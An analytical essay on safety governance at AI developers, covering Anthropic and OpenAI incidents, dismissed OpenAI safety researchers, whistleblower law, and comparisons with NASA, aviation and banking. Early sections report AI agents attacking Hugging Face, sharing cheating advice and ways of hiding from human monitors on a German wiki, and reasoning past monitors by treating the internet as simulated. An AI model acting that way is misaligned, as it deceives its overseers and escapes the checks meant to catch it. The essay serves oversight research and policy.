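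Anthropic stopped its tests within a day, while OpenAI let one continue in June, but Anthropic's decision was easier because OpenAI had just told the whole industry what to look for, and stopping had become the obvious thing to do. Anthropic's earlier decisions are more informative. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff noticed a model in training writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and threw away three days of training. In April, as faults in its training tasks accumulated, the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty.

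Anthropic chose these examples itself, but they do show it accepting delays before any public embarrassment. In the same account, Anthropic reports that automated monitors flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was creating new tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers in that position can easily get used to dismissing flags, so this may be a case of normalisation, though Anthropic doesn't explain why they dismissed these.

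Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real. Operational failures mainly require better test environments, but biased reasoning also requires changes to training. OpenAI's leaders made a similar mistake in early July, when they treated the agents' behaviour as an ordinary security problem.

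Automated monitors can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found they would have missed the incident the company considered most worrying. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Warnings that stay inside the company

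Structural secrecy does not require anyone to hide information, but companies also keep deliberate secrets. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, which shared advice on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

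Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As Nolan reports it, that denial doesn't fully answer the accusation, which was about executives. OpenAI also argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. The company did not say when it found out.

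If the employees are right, the warning reached people with authority, who kept it from outsiders, so better internal escalation wouldn't have made it public. Such silence can also keep other developers from discovering their own incidents. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed what happened with Hugging Face.

Rules that require staff to report problems also depend on whether staff think it is safe to do so. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's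 commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever account is right, the dismissals may affect how safe staff feel reporting problems.

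## What happens to staff who object

An employee who thinks the company is about to do something dangerous can tell a manager or someone outside the company, resign, or stay silent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit". He pointed out that exit can weaken voice, because the people most willing to complain are often the first to leave. A safety team that loses its most worried members may raise fewer objections, even if nobody has told the others to keep quiet.

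Much of the cost to staff who object depends on their shares. AI companies usually grant shares over several years, and an employee who leaves early normally keeps those already earned but loses the rest.

| Choice | Pay and shares | Career | Access to models and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a manager | No immediate loss, but future promotions and share grants may suffer | Colleagues may come to see the person as an obstacle | Kept |
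| Go outside | Salary and unvested shares, if the company finds out and dismisses the person | Other AI companies may hesitate to hire someone they think leaks | Lost on dismissal |
| Resign | Salary and unvested shares | Often good, since rivals and non-profits want experienced people | Lost at once |
| Stay silent | No loss | No harm, unless the danger later becomes public | Kept |

Silence can be sensible. A tester with doubts about one launch may save their objection for a worse launch, since managers soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything. But outsiders can't tell a tester who is waiting from one who has no doubts.

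### Telling a manager

Complaining internally is the easiest way to object and can work fastest, because a manager can fix the problem the same day, but it can also achieve nothing. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats wrote on 29 October 2026, citing The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

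If the account is accurate, it is the most direct public evidence that a launch schedule weakened OpenAI's monitoring before the attack. The lawmakers also complained that the company had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. Protection against retaliation would not have solved the two employees' problem, because executives heard them and disagreed.

### Studies of staff who raise concerns

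Three studies from 2021 to 2023 describe this in more detail. They cover technology companies in general and mostly concern ethical problems such as bias, privacy and surveillance, rather than catastrophic risks.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press or a new regulation. Many interviewees did this work in addition to their official jobs and got little credit for it under their employers' usual performance measures. They wanted clear responsibility for decisions and a reliable way to raise problems with senior leaders.

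For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over their work, and they struggled to express its value in the metrics companies use to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Without formal authority, they had to persuade product teams one at a time, often by drawing on personal goodwill. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals therefore bore the risk of raising a problem, and that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

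Reorganisation can break working relationships that an organisation chart doesn't show. A safety researcher may have spent two years earning the trust of the engineer who can delay a launch. If the company moves either of them, the researcher has to start again with someone who has no reason to listen.

David Gray Widder and colleagues studied the ethical concerns of a wider group of software engineers in *It's About Power* (2023), surveying 115 people and interviewing 21 across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Most respondents had little trouble identifying a problem, but many lacked the power to fix it. Some couldn't risk their income or their right to stay in the country, and others worked for organisations that profited from what they objected to. Widder and colleagues argued that companies' ethics training mainly teaches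 people to spot problems, when the harder part is getting them fixed, and that engineers need more collective power.

The studies used small samples of volunteers, so they show how pressure works but not how common it is. They also predate the current AI boom, and leading researchers now have much more bargaining power than the participants did. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, competition for talent in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also got favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to discuss their work publicly, and a few openly criticised their employers' decisions.

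Probably only the few people a company can't easily replace are free to object. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on 1 October 2026, and Axios published its report the next day.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute began on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that raised security concerns. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

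That month, OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected that they had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin reports that the security team found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with him. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

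A week later they published their own version in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They also posted explanations online. The table combines the letter with those posts as Forlini, Free Press Journal and the Associated Press reported them.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by the person's own account | Reply |
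|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, which the company told him aloud but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
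| Mikita Balesni | Tested alignment; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

All three denied leaking to The Information. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

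OpenAI rejected this. On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

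### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not published the rules it says the three broke, or what they shared and with whom. It is also unclear whether the company ever found The Information's source. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, why that justified dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

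The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because both people passing on secrets and ordinary users who care about privacy would want them. They also make the dispute harder to settle, since the researchers can't produce the deleted messages to clear themselves.

Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as confidential. Balesni says he took out the sensitive details, and all three researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI could accept that he removed some details and still consider the rest confidential. If the rules for working with outside investigators were still changing, as the researchers say, both sides could be sincere.

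Wang's case is different because the stated reason has nothing to do with outside safety groups. If her account is complete, dismissal was a harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. OpenAI's reference to several violations suggests it thinks her account is incomplete, but the company hasn't explained what is missing.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect, making other employees afraid to speak, even if the company had an innocent reason for them. Colleagues knew that the company had fired three people who worked closely with outsiders and that a guard had walked one of them out of the building, but they hadn't seen the evidence behind the dismissals. An employee who thought there was only a one in five chance that the company had punished the three for outside contact might still cancel a call with an evaluator.

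Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues had become afraid, but they have an interest in making that claim, and no public survey tests it. The three had feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to abandon its promise of embedded outside assessors, but it announced the first ones in November. Staff evidently still talked to Axios anonymously that month about unreleased models, though that doesn't show they would have felt safe being named.

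### Secrets that are also warnings

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A stolen design can save a rival months of work, and a description of how a safeguard works can help someone get past it. The threat can also come from inside. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. After that, any security team should have taken signs of a leak seriously.

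Secrecy can even help safety. If a new design makes models more capable but harder to monitor, publishing it could lead every other developer to copy it. The three researchers' complaint about the leak reflects this concern.

An outside safety expert needs to know about a design that hides a model's reasoning, because it weakens one of the companies' main safeguards. But an employee can't explain that danger properly without describing something the company wants to protect. Almost any specific warning about an unreleased model has this problem, and adding detail makes it more likely to break a confidentiality rule.

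In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, over a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts before sharing it. Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #8* reports that the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI's HR department had admitted that the dismissal was partly retaliation for writing to the board to warn about weak security. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

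The Decoder reported that a second member of the team, Pavel Izmailov, lost his job over alleged leaks that spring. In total, OpenAI has dismissed at least five safety staff over how they handled information. These dismissals look bad, but even a fair rule would affect safety researchers more, because they talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

Companies could reduce the problem by deciding in advance who may receive which information. For example, an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could see a model's design, while an academic would get only a description of its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear written rules of this kind. Such rules would also help the security team, which could then punish a real leak without giving anyone good reason to suspect another motive.

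Investigations can discourage legitimate complaints. Anthropic's planned "eyes on everything" monitoring, for example, might catch a spy or a rogue agent, but it could probably also identify an employee who had copied a test result to show a regulator. Employees may need a reporting channel that the security team cannot search.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used money to discourage former employees from criticising it. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the company-run sales that were their only way to turn that equity into cash, so those who signed still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

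OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company, putting at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox made the terms public that month. Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms within days, released most former employees from their promises and said it would not cancel vested equity.

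The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Nobody can count the criticisms that former employees decided not to publish, so the public record of OpenAI before May 2024 probably makes its staff look more contented than they were.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter objecting to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. It criticises them for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but giving few details. The confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but the signatories may also have had nothing specific to report. Senators also asked OpenAI about its employment practices in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz.

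AI companies have been slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit terms.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, then invited him to testify on 5 October about bills to regulate AI. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to appear.

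Anthropic chose Logan Graham to speak for it at the same hearing. Graham leads the team that tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, so he probably knew more than Coxon about the current ones. Coxon, who wasn't speaking for the company, could criticise it freely, but he had lost access to its models, so what he knew about them would soon be out of date.

His main warning was about the whole race to build more powerful AI, which makes him different from someone who reveals a hidden test result. Anyone can argue that the race is dangerous without access to Anthropic's files, although having worked there may make the argument more persuasive, as the alarm in Congress showed.

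Coxon's financial position is not public, but he left about two months before Anthropic's share listing, so he would normally have lost any unvested shares. Any vested shares he kept would have lost value if his warning frightened investors. This makes it harder to argue that he spoke out for money, though it does not show that he is right about the danger.

### A letter that executives signed too

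Objecting in a large group is much safer. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. They warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

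A company can't easily dismiss 394 people. If it dismissed three at random as a warning to the others, each of the 394 would have a less than 1% chance of being dismissed. Widder and colleagues' argument for collective power fits this case well.

The letter was also safe to sign because it didn't ask any company to act alone. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so employees of those companies who signed were publicly agreeing with their own leaders. The number of signatures is good evidence that many staff, including very senior ones, were worried about the pace of development, but it does little to show that they could have safely objected to their own company's next launch.

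Still, such a letter can make it easier for an individual to object. A tester who wants to delay a launch can point out that the chief research officer has publicly warned about the same danger. After July, an OpenAI manager would have found it harder to call such worries eccentric.

### How far to trust people who leave

Much of what the public knows about pressure on safety teams comes from people who have left, and they are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety, that a fifth of those talk to reporters, and that only one in a hundred of the others does. Reporters would hear from 20 worried employees and nine others. About 69% of their sources would be worried, compared with 10% of the staff.

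People who leave may also have something to gain. Some join a rival, which benefits if their old employer looks careless. Some start organisations that depend on public concern about AI, and others want to justify a difficult decision. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project.

Current employees are no more neutral than former ones. Bad news about safety could reduce the value of their shares, and they know that their managers may read whatever they say. An outsider who dismissed former employees as biased and relied on current ones would get accounts biased in the opposite direction.

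Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that the removal of three safety-minded board members had "sealed the deal" for him, and that Altman and Greg Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power". He admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. His report that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence deserves more weight than his conclusion about Altman and Brockman, because he worked among the people affected, though a manager might have described the same changes as a shift in research priorities.

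Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous a model is, so the most useful statements from former employees are ones that others can check, such as claims about a promised share of computing power or a skipped test.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some safety staff explicit protection. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish them for certain reports or use a contract to stop them from making those reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to senior officers and directors. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove,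 by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

EU law is broader in most respects. A 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work |
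| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer or a public authority |
| Going to the press | No protection under the act | Protected in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act in time |

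SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR or anyone's messages to Greenblatt, because neither METR nor Redwood Research is on the list of permitted recipients. The three researchers might have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warnings they had given their own managers. They would also have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was serious enough or that the company had broken the act.

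Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law might not have covered the two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about weak monitoring, unless they could show that the company was also breaking its published safety framework. As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than the threshold requires. The law can therefore exclude ordinary complaints that might prevent a catastrophe.

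California's AI whistleblower law leaves out many people. It covers employees who manage safety risks, but not contractors, and an engineer who builds products and happens to notice a hidden test failure may not qualify. The state's older general whistleblower law protects more kinds of employee, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal. For instance, no law requires a company to keep its models' reasoning readable.

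The EU directive has this gap too. Another problem is that most of the leading developers' safety staff work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco could report a breach of the AI Act to European regulators, but might struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

These laws can compensate employees after a company retaliates, but they give them little reason to risk reporting. Menin's proposal in New York would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a report. The payments would have to be large to matter. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a 20% share would pay at most $200,000 per violation, and only if the company is fined. For an employee with $10 million in unvested shares, even a 5% risk of dismissal means an expected loss of $500,000.

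Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm may accept the personal consequences of reporting. The more useful protection for them may be a regulator who can understand the report, keep its source secret and act before the launch.

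## What other high-risk industries do to protect internal safety functions

Two days after OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, their former colleague David Robinson argued in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken and that AI developers needed safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Robinson had recently resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

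Spaceflight, aviation and banking have all tried to protect employees whose checks slow down other people's work. These protections have often failed, and an AI developer can learn at least as much from the failures as from the successes.

### The argument about trial and error

Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as models improve. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without a collapse.

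In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), the employee doesn't blame his former colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working. He thought they were too busy to consider big changes. That is easy to believe, since there were 12 launches in three and a half years, or one every three and a half months.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He added that the company was improving its security and monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. His reply supports the claim that OpenAI fixes problems, but he didn't address Robinson's point about experience.

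In its post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for gradual release because nobody can predict every problem from theory, and the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company also says it borrows the idea of layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its history. He worried that OpenAI would require too much proof of a danger before acting on it.

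An example from July 2026 supports OpenAI's side. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw bad behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access. More testing beforehand might have caught some of this behaviour, but probably not all of it.

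Aviation also learned much from accidents, so Robinson's contrast is a little too sharp. Trial and error works when a failure is small enough to recover from, someone notices it, and the next system is similar enough for the lesson to apply. OpenAI's limited internal release met these conditions, but the attack on Hugging Face met them much less well because OpenAI took days to notice it and another company suffered the damage.

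### NASA and the money for safety

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch 16 days earlier. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted damaged seals before the Challenger accident.

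According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organisation had as much to do with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as the foam that struck its wing. The board found that safety staff had said little and had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, although NASA had at first told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem".

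Part of the problem at NASA was how it funded safety work. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months but didn't give it that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for funding. Government auditors complained in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still hadn't changed this by the time of the Columbia accident in 2003.

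The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The authority would set technical standards, independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and have two other powers that matter a lot for AI developers.

Only the technical authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly with something that doesn't meet a requirement. A programme under pressure could therefore no longer exempt itself from requirements. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

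The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This would guard directly against normalisation of deviance, because people who had got used to a warning sign would no longer decide whether it was normal. At OpenAI in June 2026, such an authority could have decided whether agents using a server as a message board were an expected part of a hacking test.

After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, which separates the manager responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers who decide what is technically acceptable. The manager can choose only among options the engineers have approved. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, although better technology probably also helped.

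NASA created technical authorities, and they faced a serious test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. Griffin had reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that further delay would put more pressure on later flights.

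Even after the reform, safety officials could not block a launch that the head of the agency wanted, but the public knew who had objected, why, and who had overruled them.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

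NASA's later record is also mixed. In 2024, NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts after thruster failures. It attributed the dangerous conditions partly to "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns". NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). NASA had its technical authorities throughout, so a separate line of authority evidently doesn't remove schedule pressure.

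### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing needed the approval of these "authorised representatives", which gave them legal powers that no safety tester at an AI company has. But Boeing paid them, and after a change in 2009 it also selected and managed them.

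Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee investigated, and its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020), contains a survey that a whistleblower gave the committee.

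Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, while the company was certifying the 737 MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey also covered other Boeing work, and perceived pressure doesn't show that anyone approved something unsafe. Still, the survey is better evidence than the public has about any AI company, because nearly all of that evidence comes from a few people who have spoken out.

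The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. They may not have seen it as their duty, which is itself a problem because their role was to represent the FAA's interests.

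In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and give them advisers from its own staff, and allowed it to fine companies that interfere with them. Boeing also reorganised its unit. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first.

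In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. According to the FAA, the representative had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. The case suggests that representatives still face pressure, but that the FAA can now discover it and punish the company.

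Boeing's representatives had official authority, but many of them were still afraid to use it. Safety staff at AI companies increasingly produce evidence for regulators, which puts them in a similar but weaker position. A law that relies on their reports would need to protect their pay and promotion as well as their right to complain.

### Risk officers in banks

Bank traders and lenders often earn bonuses quickly on deals that may lose money years later, so banks employ risk officers to limit the deals they can make. Before the 2008 financial crisis, risk officers at some banks had little standing, and a trader who brought in large profits could usually get a meeting with the chief executive more easily than the risk officer warning about that trader's deals.

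In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied whether this standing matters. They used data from the mid-1990s to 2010 on just over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The index includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also includes how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

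Extreme risk here means a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower extreme risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year also went with lower extreme risk in the next.

A bank that was already cautious might both appoint a strong risk officer and take fewer risks. Suppose half of all banks are cautious, with a 5% chance of a severe loss, and half are bold, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, and that these officers have no effect. Then 8% of the banks with strong risk officers would have severe losses, compared with 17% of the others.

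Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes fixed differences in caution between banks. It doesn't remove the effect of a new chief executive who makes the bank more cautious and promotes the risk officer in the same year. The study also can't show which part of the index matters most. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid provided some evidence on that in 2012, finding that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

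US rules now require large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and whose pay is consistent with judging risk objectively. These rules don't guarantee that a bank will fill the post, or fill it well. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023.

### Three lines at an AI developer

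Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The people who run the work form the first line and manage its risks day to day. A second line of risk and compliance staff sets limits and checks whether the first line follows them. Internal auditors, the third line, check both and report to the board.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, suggests how AI companies could use this model. He argues that it could expose risks nobody is responsible for and give the board better information. The table applies the model to the jobs at an AI developer.

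| Line | At a bank | At an AI developer | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Traders and lenders | Researchers who train models, product teams, engineers who build safeguards | How do we make this work safely? |
| Second | Risk and compliance officers | Staff who judge whether a model is too dangerous, and staff who set security rules | Is it safe enough to continue? |
| Third | Internal auditors | Internal auditors with access to tests, logs and decisions | Do the checks work as the company claims? |

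On this view, many people with "safety" in their job title belong to the first line, including researchers who train models to refuse hacking requests. A company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have a very small second line.

OpenAI's structure does not clearly separate these lines, because the same vice president oversees research and safety. Its Safety Advisory Group does second-line work but only advises the company's leaders. The group has no guaranteed route to the board, which a bank regulator would probably question.

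Schuett argues for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors would check whether the testing process worked, without needing to repeat every biological or hacking test. They would also tell the board what they found and give employees somewhere to take concerns.

An auditor at OpenAI could have picked 50 closed security alerts at random and traced who received each one and why they closed it. If staff had wrongly dismissed 5% of alerts, a sample of 50 would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one mistake. An auditor could also have asked how much computing power the Superalignment team was getting and compared it with the promised 20%. This comparison would have forced someone to decide what the promise meant while the team still existed.

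Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. There is also little good evidence that the three lines reduce accidents. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the three-lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks formally had all three lines, but responsibilities were unclear and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

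A company can go public without having internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected. Internal auditors may also spend their time on a company's accounts and never look at how it tests its models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

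Engineers usually interpret aviation's standard for the worst failures as less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

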